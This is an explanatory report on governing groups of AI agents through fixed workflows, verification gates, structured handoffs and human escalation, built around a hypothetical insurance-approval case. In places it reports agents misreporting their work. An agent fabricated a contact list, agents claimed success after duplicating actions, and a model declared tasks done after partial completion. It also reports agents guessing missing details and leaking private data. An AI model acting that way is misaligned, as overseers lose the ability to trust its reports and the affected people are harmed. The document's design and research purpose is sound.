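# Governing groups of AI agents through workflows: fixed order, explicit context, verification gates and human escalation

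## What is a governed agent workflow, and which failures is it meant to prevent?

A governed agent workflow is a procedure in which AI agents do some or all of the steps, and the software that runs the procedure enforces the organisation's rules. The rules set the order of the steps, what information each step uses, what must pass a check before the work continues, and when the work must stop and wait for a person. Within each step, the agent chooses how to do the task. Organisations have long managed human staff in much the same way, with written procedures, forms and second signatures.

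In this setting, an agent is a large language model run in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools (by searching a database or filling in a form, for example), observes the result, and starts again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, describes this loop and treats it as what makes a system an agent, so a single question and answer with a language model doesn't qualify. The loop allows an agent to change course when something fails, but it also means that nobody can write down beforehand exactly what the agent will do.

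### An illustrative case: approving a medical procedure

Suppose a surgeon asks a health insurer to approve a knee replacement, and the insurer assigns four AI agents to the request. This hypothetical case is simpler than a real one would be.

| Stage | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Coverage lookup | An agent finds the clause of the patient's plan that covers or excludes the operation |
| Medical-necessity review | An agent reads the records and gives a finding on each of the insurer's written criteria, with the page that supports it |
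| Gate | A verifier checks the findings against the records |
| Risk identification | An agent lists missing records, contradictions and any reason why delay would be dangerous |
| Draft decision | An agent drafts an approval or a refusal, with reasons |
| Gate | A verifier checks the draft against the surgeon's request; doubtful cases go to a clinician |

Each of the four jobs is a step, meaning one bounded piece of work for one agent, program or person. The workflow is the set of steps and the rules for which one runs next. An orchestrator, which can be a program or a model, applies those rules. At this insurer, it is an ordinary program with the order above written into it. A handoff is the passing of results from one step to another, such as from the coverage lookup to the review.

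For every step, the insurer has also written a stated outcome, a condition that must be true for the step to count as done. A verifier checks whether the condition holds. The verifier may be a program, a model or a person, as long as it didn't do the work itself. A gate is a point the workflow cannot pass without a successful check or an approval. Escalation means pausing the workflow and giving the decision to a person. The insurer escalates to a clinician on its staff, for example when two doctors' notes contradict each other.

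### A fixed path with free agents inside it

The word "workflow" needs some care because a widely used definition contrasts it with "agent". *Building effective agents*, a guide published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves "workflow" for systems that run models and tools "through predefined code paths", which a programmer sets in advance. It uses "agent" for systems in which the model decides as it goes along what to do next and how to use its tools. Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can foresee the number of steps. It also warned that an agent's autonomy brings higher costs and the potential for errors to compound.

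A governed workflow combines a path fixed in code with steps in which an agent chooses its own actions. The insurer's programmers fix the outer path, so that the review always follows the coverage lookup and no decision reaches the surgeon without passing the last gate. Within the review, the agent decides which of perhaps two hundred pages of records to open first, whether to look for an older X-ray, and when it has seen enough. Anthropic's guide already describes most of these parts, including the "gate", a programmatic check between one model call and the next, and agents that pause at checkpoints for human feedback. In the guide's simplest chain, each step is one model call with a narrow task. In a governed workflow, a step can be an entire agent loop with dozens of actions, so the gate after it has more possible errors to catch.

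Researchers in another field, who study how organisations manage their procedures, have arrived at the same arrangement. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) calls it "framed autonomy", meaning that an agent chooses how to act within the limits of a process, whereas automation executes predefined tasks exactly as specified. The paper is a manifesto by academics and industry specialists, and it calls for empirical work to test its assumptions. It shows that the two fields have converged on a design, but not that the design works.

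### Older than agents

Insurers used workflow software decades before they had language models. In 1995 the Workflow Management Coalition, a group of companies that set out to standardise such software, issued Hollingsworth's *The Workflow Reference Model*, which names insurance first among the office businesses that relied on the technology. It defines a workflow management system as software that runs workflows in an order "driven by a computer representation of the workflow logic". A component called the engine read this representation and started each activity, as an orchestrator does today. Companies could change the procedure without rewriting the programs that did the individual tasks, because the two were kept separate.

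The dependency rule dates from the same period. Van der Aalst's *The Application of Petri Nets to Workflow Management* (1998) gave each task preconditions, which should hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. A postcondition is similar to the stated outcome. The paper's typical example of a highly structured, high-volume workflow was insurance claims processing. In 2004, *Workflow Resource Patterns*, by Russell, ter Hofstede and colleagues, added an account of who does the work. A piece of work comes into existence once its preconditions hold, and the system then offers or assigns it to a "resource", which can be human or non-human (mostly plant and equipment).

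Second approvals and escalation are old features too. YAWL, an open-source workflow language from the same research circle, supports the four-eyes principle, under which one person cannot both perform a sensitive task and approve it. The Workflow Management Coalition's glossary lists escalation, work reassignment and audit information among the functions workflow systems typically provide.

*A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes older workflow systems as rigorous about structure but poor at adapting to situations nobody anticipated. Agents can adapt, but their reports of finished work are less reliable. When a conventional program reported that it had finished a task, it had usually done what its programmers wrote. An agent's report is generated text, and the agent may produce it without having finished the task. This is the main reason verifiers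 are a much larger part of agent workflows than postconditions were of the older ones.

### Three ways a group of agents goes wrong

The Gradient Institute argues that an organisation can't rely only on choosing good agents and testing each one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The 2026 report describes how groups fail even when one organisation controls every agent, as the insurer does.

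Miscommunication at handoffs is the most ordinary of these failures. A sender may pass on something false, a receiver may misread something true, or an agent may act against the reasoning it has just given the others. A sender may also leave out a detail that the receiver then fills in without asking. Reid and colleagues give a constructed example in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a plain-text request that is accurate but omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city.

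The same thing could happen at the insurer if the coverage agent wrote "covered, subject to prior physiotherapy" and the review agent read the condition as already met. A governed workflow guards against this by stating explicitly what each step receives and must pass on, preferably in a form with required fields, so that an empty field stops the work.

A cascade occurs when one agent makes an error and the next accepts it as valid input. The error can then pass unnoticed from agent to agent, with more serious consequences at each step, whereas in a single-agent system it would stay contained. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they inherited.

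They also describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look it up. The Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

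Gates between steps are meant to stop errors from cascading. At the insurer, an undetected error in the medical-necessity review would do the most damage, because both later steps build on its findings, so a gate follows that review. A fixed order without gates gives no such protection. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a forecasting run in which agents kept to a strict sequence, but the later stages committed to a confident, unfounded probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

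The remaining failure is that each agent may do its own part correctly while nobody checks the whole against the original task. Reid and colleagues call this the "task verification gap" and class it as a condition that makes other failures, including cascades, more likely. Suppose the surgeon had asked for the operation and a three-night hospital stay. The coverage agent looks up only the operation, the review agent assesses it, and the draft approves it. Every step meets its stated outcome, but the surgeon still has no answer about the stay. The verifier at the last gate therefore needs the surgeon's original request as well as the summary passed down the chain.

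Escalation handles the cases that the other controls can't settle, since the records may be ambiguous. Agents also work fast enough that an error can pass through several steps before anyone looks, so a pause lets a person decide before the output takes effect. This works only while reviewers have time to read what they approve, and Reid and colleagues count overloaded reviewers as a separate failure. Verifiers have a similar weakness, because a model that checks another model's work may miss the same errors.

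### How much of the trouble is miscoordination?

The best-known failure figures come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,642 traces (full records of agents at work) from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts analysed 150 traces closely and derived 14 kinds of failure, with high agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled most of the rest. The 14 kinds fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. Misalignment between agents made up about 32% of the failures, which is the source of the common claim that miscoordination causes one failure in three.

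That number is a share of observed failures and doesn't measure how often agent groups fail. It comes from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generation, well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so the proportions may have changed. It also covers more than handoffs. About 13 of the 32 percentage points are mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its action, which a better form would do little to fix.

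Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments an organisation can make, whereas Cemri and colleagues doubt that message formats alone will suffice. The breakdown of the figures seems to support Cemri and colleagues, at least for this group of failures. A required field can expose missing information, but it can't show whether the value is correct or whether the agent will act on it. Checking the result can catch more of these failures. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall objective in one experiment, success rose by 15.6%.

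*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three groups to three places where an organisation can intervene: the specification of each agent's task and role, the handoffs, and the criteria for completion. In the insurer's workflow, these correspond to the fixed order and written instructions, the forms that pass between steps, and the gates. The paper argues for this match, but nobody has measured it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring without meaningful validation can make an unreliable system look trustworthy, and this applies to every gate.

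The figures also have a limited scope, because the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. The insurer's four agents fit that description. But if the surgeon's office uses its own agent to submit the request and answer questions about it, the group gains a member that the insurer can neither inspect nor instruct. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations easily miss this if they designed their system expecting a human on the other side. The insurer's gates can still check what comes in from outside, but its rules on order and context don't apply to the outside agent.

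## How does a workflow fix the order of the work, and can the design be checked before it runs?

Workflow software represents the order of the work as a graph. Each step is a node, and each arrow between two nodes is a move that the workflow permits. An arrow can carry a condition, and the orchestrator then follows it only if the condition is true. If no arrow runs from the coverage lookup to the risk identification, no agent can make that jump, whatever it writes in its output. Here is the insurer's workflow as a graph, without its limits on repetition:

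```
request
   |
   v
coverage lookup ------ plan excludes operation ------+
   |                                                 |
   | plan covers operation                           |
   v                                                 |
medical-necessity review <---+                       |
   |                         | fails                 |
   v                         |                       |
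GATE: findings vs records ---+                       |
   |                                                 |
   | passes                                          |
   v                                                 |
risk identification                                  |
   |                                                 |
   v                                                 |
draft decision <-------------+                       |
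   |                         | fails                 |
   v                         |                       |
GATE: draft vs request ------+                       |
   |                |                                |
   | passes         | doubtful                       |
   |                v                                |
   |            clinician                            |
   |                |                                |
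   v                v                                |
send decision <--------------------------------------+
```

### One run through the graph

A run begins when the surgeon's request arrives. The orchestrator looks for a step whose dependencies are met, meaning that all its inputs exist. Only the coverage lookup qualifies, because it needs just the request and the patient's plan. The orchestrator starts that agent, waits for it to return, and stores its output, such as a clause number and the value "covered". It then evaluates the conditions on the arrows leaving the step. The plan covers the operation, so the medical-necessity review starts, with the stored clause among its inputs.

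If the verifier at the first gate finds that a cited page doesn't support one of the findings, the orchestrator follows the "fails" arrow and the review runs again. This loop needs a limit because the agent and verifier could otherwise keep disagreeing forever. The insurer allows three attempts and then gives the case to a clinician. A timeout limits how long the workflow waits for a step that never returns. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* similarly recommends low retry limits with growing pauses, a quarantine path for runs that keep failing, and a log of every transition with its inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

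Microsoft's *Conductor*, an open-source tool from May 2026, reads such a graph from a text file. In its format, the insurer's first gate might look like this:

```yaml
- name: findings_gate
  prompt: |
    Compare {{ medical_necessity_review.output.findings }} with the records.
  output:
    supported: { type: boolean }
  routes:
    - to: risk_identification
      when: "{{ output.supported }}"
    - to: medical_necessity_review
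```

The `output` lines require a yes-or-no value called `supported`. The `routes` lines are the arrows. Conductor reads them from top to bottom and takes the first one whose condition matches. The second route has no condition, so it catches everything else, and only a clear "true" lets the work continue. This kind of gate is called fail-closed because it blocks the work if the result is missing or unclear. If a programmer swapped the two routes, the unconditional one would always match, and every review would loop until it hit the limit.

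Conductor routes the work without using a model, so routing adds no model charges, and the same output always leads to the same next step. Conductor guarantees that the run follows the verifier's answer, but a model produced that answer, which can still be wrong.

A badly worded condition can also make a gate allow actions it should block. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system for holding agents to written policies, puts an authorisation step before every tool that changes something. Its instructions warn against conditions such as "has the agent checked eligibility?", which become true once the check has run, even if the customer is ineligible. The condition has to be that the customer is eligible.

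### Pausing for days without paying twice

A clinician may take three days to answer. The orchestrator doesn't need to keep running during that time, because it can save a checkpoint, which records the steps that have finished, what they produced, and what the run is waiting for. Another machine can load the checkpoint later and continue the run.

Resuming from a checkpoint is harder when the workflow triggers actions outside itself. Suppose that approving an operation also pays a deposit to the hospital. If the orchestrator's machine crashes after the bank accepts the payment but before the orchestrator records it, the checkpoint still lists the deposit as unpaid, and the resumed run pays it again.

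*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tests how five widely used agent frameworks handle pauses and crashes. The tests replaced the models with simple deterministic programs and counted every action that took effect, independently of the frameworks' own records. No two frameworks behaved alike. LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after pausing for a person, but it did after a crash, even when it had already saved the result. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows repeats the part of a step that comes before a pause. According to its documentation, developers should make that part safe to repeat. The pydantic-graph framework couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step.

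When several processes resumed the same paused approval at once, the approved action usually happened once per process, so ten processes could make ten payments. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before any step starts, so that one succeeds and the others are refused. In LangGraph, a test resumed the same checkpoint with "yes" and then with "no", and got the result for "yes" both times. A clinician who went back to a saved approval to refuse it would therefore get the approval again. These tests used particular releases, most of them from July 2026, and they don't measure how often such failures happen in practice.

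Good records solve only part of this, because the bank's reply can get lost and the orchestrator may never find out whether its action took effect. The obvious precaution is to check whether the action happened before retrying it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works by running nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes in which services timed out or failed. When the action had already happened and only the reply was missing, the strongest models almost always checked first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, which produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes.

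Li proves that better models won't close this gap. Suppose a request has either vanished or is merely slow. Until the slow request arrives, the agent observes the same things in both cases. An agent that resends to finish the job in the first case will therefore also resend in the second, and both requests will arrive. Waiting helps only if the delay has a known maximum. In tests with delays from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour completed the action exactly once in only 84% of episodes.

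An idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request, can prevent duplicates. The service carries out the request with a given label at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. Offering such keys on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry, so it is better for the workflow to create the key than the agent. The insurer could build one from the request number and the name of the step, save it before the payment goes out, and reuse it for every retry and after every crash. If the bank doesn't accept keys, a payment whose outcome is uncertain should go to a person. The agent's own report won't reliably reveal a duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated something.

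### Should the order be in a prompt or in a program?

Instead of building a graph, an organisation can write the order into the agent's instructions. For example, the prompt can tell the agent to look up the coverage, then review the records, and never send a decision before the check. This prompt replaces a lot of software, and the same model does the work and decides what comes next.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a language model can't be made to control the order of steps reliably. Looping, branching and sequencing are correct only if they happen exactly as specified, and programming languages guarantee that. A language model draws every output from a probability distribution, including the output that names the next step. Better prompts and models make the right choice more likely but not certain. In the paper's example, an agent must fetch and summarise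 eight web pages. A model controlling the loop may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early, whereas a three-line loop in a program visits all eight.

The errors also add up over a long task. If each decision about order is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then *n* decisions are all right with probability *pⁿ*. Fifty decisions are all right only about 61% of the time at 99% per decision, and about 95% of the time at 99.9%.

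This seems correct as a claim about guarantees, and the insurer wants a guarantee for a rule like "no decision leaves before the last gate". It is weaker as a prediction of how often agents fail, because the formula treats each error as final, while an agent that observes its results may notice the missing page and go back for it. The insurer's main path also has only about six decisions about order, and at 99.9% each they would all be right in more than 99% of runs. That rate may still be too low for an insurer that handles a million requests a year, but it would be fine for an office that drafts internal memos.

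Moving the order into code also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Qi and colleagues allow a program to ask a model "which stage next?" and branch on the reply. The program will not omit a stage by accident, but if the model answers wrongly, the run takes the wrong branch.

Their experimental evidence is encouraging but thin. The comparison covers three areas of OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer's desktop, and takes its baselines from the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone had a success rate of 72.1% with up to 100 steps, and the best other system reached 80.4%. Their agent used the same model inside a program that controlled the loop, and it reached 86.8% with at most 15 steps. The two Claude agents also differ in other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from having a program control the loop.

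*A harness for every task* (2026), by two Anthropic engineers, describes the same weakness from experience with the company's coding tool. They write that when Claude plans and works in one long conversation, it sometimes declares a job done after finishing only part of it, such as 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It can also lose track of the original goal as the software summarises earlier parts of the conversation. The engineers were promoting a product that addresses these problems, but they were also admitting a fault in their company's model.

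The case for letting a model choose the order is strongest when the task may change partway through. Suppose the records show, halfway through the review, that the patient needs a repair to an earlier knee replacement, which falls under another clause with other criteria. The insurer's graph has no arrow back to the coverage lookup, so the fixed workflow either continues with the wrong criteria or stops. An agent that planned its own work could look up the new clause. Microsoft concedes this point for Conductor and advises letting a model decide what comes next if the task has to be restructured around what is found along the way. Qi and colleagues don't dispute it either, at least for open-ended exploration.

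This gives the insurer a reason to add more arrows between stages, and perhaps a step in which a model picks the next stage from a written list. It is a poor reason to remove the gates, because the insurer can let a model send a case back to the coverage lookup without also letting it send a decision to the surgeon.

### When a model writes the script

Since May 2026, another option has been to have a model write the program that fixes the order, which ordinary software then runs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, introduced these "dynamic workflows", and GitHub followed in October with a version for its Copilot assistant. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude writes a short JavaScript program for the task, with commands that start one agent, start one for each item in a list, or run several at once. The program holds the loops, the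 branches and the intermediate results. A run can use up to 1,000 agents.

Anthropic engineers argue that a workflow people write to cover every case tends to be generic, whereas a script made for one task can fit it closely. The largest example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is the conversion of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. The new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests, though it was not yet in production when Anthropic described it.

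Qi and colleagues object that any plan written by a model is itself a sampled output, and if it is wrong or incomplete, the program will still execute it exactly. A script removes one source of error, because its loop will run as written. But unless somebody reads the script first, whether the loop is the right one depends on the model.

Claude Code can show a workflow's planned phases and full script before a run, but often nobody has to review them. In manual mode it asks for approval before every run, unless the user has waived the question for a saved workflow. In auto mode it stops asking once the user has approved one workflow, and in some other modes it never asks. Anthropic recommends auto mode for dynamic workflows, so a person may approve one script and never see the later ones. The agents' individual tool calls still go through the usual permission checks, but those checks cover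 single actions and do little to show whether the steps come in a sensible order.

Someone who approves a script from its list of phases also can't see important details, such as how it handles a failed step. In *Dynamic Workflows*, the developer Anton Sizikov (2026) shows the core of a script that Copilot produced when he asked it to turn an old customer-support procedure into a dynamic workflow. The script translates a message, judges the customer's mood and chooses a matching agent to reply. If the mood step returns nothing, the script sets the mood to "Neutral", carries on, and marks the final output as degraded. This is harmless in a support reply, but at the insurer, a script that read a missing coverage result as "covered" would approve operations whose coverage nobody had checked. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation also carries on after failures. It audits a list of files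 with one agent each and drops any agent that failed, so the final list has no entry for the unaudited files.

The two products also differ in how a person can step in during a run. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) lists checkpoints at which a workflow pauses until the user has reviewed the results. A Claude Code workflow can't ask the user for a decision midway, so Anthropic advises running each stage as a separate workflow if someone has to sign off between them. If one agent fails, relaunching the Claude Code workflow repeats that agent and every agent that started after it, including those that had finished. This wastes money if the agents only read files, but an insurer's agent that had already sent a letter could send it again.

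A model can still write the script. Both products let users save a script and share it alongside the rest of a project's code, where colleagues can review it like any other program. Claude could draft the insurer's workflow, a programmer and a clinician could correct it, and the insurer could then run that version for every request. AWS recommends keeping workflow definitions under version control and limiting who may change them. Once a workflow has been reviewed and protected in this way, it matters little whether a person or a model wrote the first draft. Generating a new script for each request would be much harder to defend, because the insurer would no longer be using the rules it had approved.

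### Checking the graph before it runs

A reviewer can miss a bad arrow, particularly in a large graph. Because the graph exists before any agent starts, a program can search all of it, including branches that testers would rarely trigger. Conductor has a command that does a simple version of this search, reporting missing references and steps that no path reaches.

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, go further, with a tool that reads workflows from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. These frameworks describe order in different ways. LangGraph has explicit nodes and arrows, CrewAI has a list of tasks, AutoGen lets agents take turns in a group chat, and Google's kit nests agents inside one another. Agentproof translates all of them into one kind of graph. It labels each node by type (a model call, a tool, a branching point or a human step, for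 example) and each arrow as direct, conditional, parallel or part of a loop. It then runs six checks:

| Check | Fault it finds |
|---|---|
| The start leads to every exit | An ending that no run can reach |
| Every step that a run can reach leads to some exit | Agents that circle forever |
| Every step except an exit has an outgoing arrow | Work that silently stops |
| Every arrow out of a branching point is conditional | A choice with no stated condition |
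| The graph contains a human step | A workflow with no human review |
| Every tool step names its tools | A step whose powers are unknown |

When a check fails, the tool usually prints the path that leads to the fault. In the paper's main example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. Urgent emails still go out, but ordinary ones stop at the draft step. A test that used only urgent emails would not reveal the fault.

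The basic check for a human step is weak because a single reviewer anywhere in the graph satisfies it. A stricter version tests whether a person always comes before a particular tool. Agentproof deletes every human step from the graph, then searches from the start of the workflow. If it can still reach the tool, some path to the tool avoids human review.

The tool also accepts rules about time, such as "after an email draft, a human review must follow". It turns each rule into a state machine with states such as idle, waiting for a review, and violated. It then explores every path through the graph while tracking the machine's state, and reports any path that ends in a violation. These rules can require that something happen later, but not that it happened earlier. For example, one rule in the paper is meant to secure approval for software releases, but it requires only that a deployment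 lead to an approval. A workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards would satisfy it. As the paper defines the machine, a violation occurs only if a second deployment comes before any approval, so a single deployment that is never approved also passes. To enforce "human review before this tool", the insurer needs the stricter path check.

Xavier and colleagues tried the tool on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, with typical mistakes included. It found structural faults in five and found that ten had no human step, though some of those ten did such low-risk work that they arguably needed none. The test shows that the tool can find known kinds of fault, but not how common those faults are in real companies. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps, so speed is not an obstacle.

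The translation into a graph is more fragile. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake the insurer's "clinician" step for a model call and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, it could count a step called "human_review" as human even if a model does the reviewing. The tool also assumes that every branch is possible, so it may warn about paths that no real case would take. If the workflow changes while it runs, the earlier result no longer applies.

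The stricter path check finds a fault in the insurer's graph. The rule is that no decision may reach the surgeon without passing the last gate or a clinician. Delete both from the drawing, start at the request, and "send decision" is still within reach:

request → coverage lookup → send decision

The arrow on the right causes this. A programmer presumably added it to save work, since an operation that the plan excludes needs no medical review. But it lets one agent refuse a patient's operation based on its reading of one clause, with no check. If the agent mistakes a knee replacement for an excluded cosmetic procedure, the refusal goes straight out. Pointing the arrow at the draft decision instead would fix this, because excluded cases would skip the medical review but still go through the last gate.

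After the repair, the checker would find no path that bypasses the gate. It would give the same result even if the verifier there approved every draft, because Agentproof examines the arrows and does not judge what a model writes.

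## What should each step be told?

An arrow in the graph determines only when a step starts. The orchestrator must also assemble the step context, which consists of all the instructions, inputs, evidence and permissions the step receives. An agent that starts in a fresh conversation has no information about the case beyond this context and whatever its tools can fetch.

The insurer writes the context down as a record with eight parts. Here is the one for the medical-necessity review:

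```yaml
step: medical_necessity_review
goal: Find out which of the insurer's criteria the records support
role: Assess the evidence. Do not approve or refuse the operation.
inputs:
  operation: { value: knee replacement, source: "request, p. 1" }
  knee:      { value: null, source: null }
  clause:    { value: "14.2", source: "coverage lookup, plan p. 31" }
evidence: [patient_records, written_criteria]
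permissions: { read: [patient_records, written_criteria], write: [] }
output_format: For each criterion, a finding (met, not met, unclear) and a page
stated_outcome: Every criterion has a finding that the cited page supports
unknown:
  - The file contains no X-ray from the past year
```

The `knee` field is empty because the surgeon's form didn't specify left or right. Suppose the records show arthritis in both knees, and the left is worse. An agent that had to produce an answer would probably assume the left knee. If the surgeon meant the right, the agent would cite real pages about the wrong joint. The insurer therefore makes `knee` a required input. The orchestrator finds it empty, doesn't start the agent, and records this instead:

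```yaml
status: needs_information
missing: [knee]
question: Is the operation on the left or the right knee?
send_to: surgeon's office
```

The `unknown` list is for gaps that don't have to stop the work. Without a recent X-ray, for example, the agent may have to mark one criterion "unclear", but it can still assess the others.

A program can check for missing information only if somebody anticipated that it might be missing. An agent may find another gap halfway through the review, so its output format needs to let it ask for more information. Davis, in engineering advice published by GitHub, recommends giving agents a short list of permitted actions that includes "request-more-info". The software rejects any output that isn't on the list.

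Agents don't reliably ask for missing information on their own. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The agent picked Apple and added it. When the user later named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too but left Apple on the list.

Asking also helps with some gaps more than others. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents working from incomplete instructions, estimates how agents would do if they got the information they requested. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, answers raised success by about 15 percentage points. They did much less to prevent broken constraints. Agents with missing context violated constraints more often than agents with ambiguous context, and the gap stayed at about 34 points even with answers. One likely reason is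 that an agent has no cause to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. The insurer should therefore put limits and permissions in the record from the start and have the software that runs the tools enforce them.

### Handoffs with required fields

Reid and colleagues contrast the travel-booking agent that guessed the missing details with a structured version, in which the chatbot must fill in a form giving the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. The chatbot doesn't have the airport or the class, so it leaves those fields empty. The booking agent finds the blanks, stops, and asks the chatbot to get the details from the contractor. It books the flight only when the form is complete.

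A missing airport is easier to notice as a blank in a form than as an omission in a fluent sentence. But the form has to accept blank fields. If it didn't, the chatbot might invent a cabin class to submit the form, and the booking agent would have no reason to stop.

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* calls a handoff a data contract. The sender has to know what to include, and the receiver has to know what to expect. Otherwise the receiver asks for missing information, which takes extra messages, or guesses, which introduces errors. AWS recommends passing on the task description, the completed work, any stored material and the reason for the handoff, along with a version number for the format so that the receiver can reject an incompatible handoff.

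Davis likewise advises treating a malformed handoff as a broken contract and having the workflow retry, repair or escalate it before the bad data spreads. Davis also attributes most failures of multi-agent workflows to missing structure rather than the models' abilities, but gives no figures, and the failure counts of Cemri and colleagues suggest a smaller share.

### Valid but false

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a message must have and the kind of value each takes. Suppose the review must report how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient completed. A schema check rejects the output if the number is missing or if the agent wrote "several". But it accepts "12" even if the records show two weeks, because it doesn't compare the value with the records.

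Such errors are common. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), some models followed the required schema more than 97% of the time but still got 17–31% of the individual values wrong. The insurer could run a schema check on every handoff, find almost nothing wrong, and still pass on many false values.

Each value should come with its origin, meaning the document and page it came from, the step that produced it, and whether anyone has checked it. If the review reports "12, records p. 88", a verifier can open page 88 instead of searching the whole file. The origin can also show whether the agent searched for physiotherapy and found none or never looked, which an empty field can't show.

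Reid and colleagues similarly recommend labelling shared files with who created them and on what evidence. In the case of the invented contact list, such a label would have shown that an agent made the empty file while looking for the list. They don't present this as a complete fix. An agent can cite a page that doesn't support its claim, so somebody still has to check the page.

### How much earlier work to pass on

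Microsoft's Conductor has three settings for what an agent receives from earlier steps. They would have quite different effects on the insurer's risk identification:

| Setting | What a step receives | What the risk agent would get |
|---|---|---|
| `accumulate` (the default) | All earlier outputs | The coverage result, the findings and the verifier's answer |
| `last_only` | The previous step's output | Only the verifier's answer, "supported: true" |
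| `explicit` | The outputs that the workflow names | The coverage result and the findings, if the programmer named them |

`last_only` works when each step transforms the previous result, such as when one step translates a letter and the next shortens it. It fails here because the previous step is a gate, and its output contains none of the medical findings.

`accumulate` is convenient in a short workflow, but the total amount of reading grows quickly as steps are added. If every step produces one output and reads all the earlier ones, a workflow with *n* steps reads *n*(*n* − 1)/2 outputs in total, which is 6 for four steps and 780 for forty. Microsoft reports that `explicit` uses far fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) in larger workflows. It also found isolated agents easier to debug, because without isolation an early output can influence a much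 later step in ways that are hard to trace.

Old information can also make an agent's work worse. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested agents that itemised expenses in Microsoft's finance software. Those that kept only their last five tool calls did better than those that kept the full history. The paper's explanation is that early results described a form that had since changed, so an agent with the full history could copy an outdated value. The insurer has a similar risk whenever a review fails the gate and runs again, because the draft agent may use a rejected finding if it stays in the context.

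Privacy is another reason to pass on less information. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and others in which models summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit instructions not to. Leaving the information out is safer than telling an agent to keep it secret. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each person served. They also describe agents that work with placeholders, which a trusted program replaces with the real data at the end. The insurer's draft agent could write a letter this way without receiving the patient's name.

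They also advise narrowing permissions at each handoff. The draft agent shouldn't inherit the right to pay a deposit just because another part of the workflow has it. A request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone authorised the payment.

### The case for sharing everything

When steps are isolated, a later step may lack something it needs because nobody thought to pass it on. Yan (2025) made this argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird while another builds the bird. The first produces scenery that looks like Super Mario, and the second a bird that moves wrongly. A third agent then has to combine the two.

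Yan recommended sharing agents' full traces because earlier conversation and tool calls also shape what a task means, so copying the original task to both agents isn't enough. Even with full traces, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's decisions as they make them. Yan argued that every action carries implicit decisions, and that conflicting ones lead to bad results. By default, Yan recommended using a single agent that works through the task in order, with a model to compress the history if it gets too long.

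This objection also applies to the insurer. Suppose the review agent counts a course of physiotherapy that the patient abandoned halfway, and marks the criterion "met". The draft agent then writes that the patient completed the course. The full trace would have shown the decision to count the abandoned course, but the form had no field for it. Conductor's `accumulate` setting wouldn't help, because it passes on only outputs, not the work behind them.

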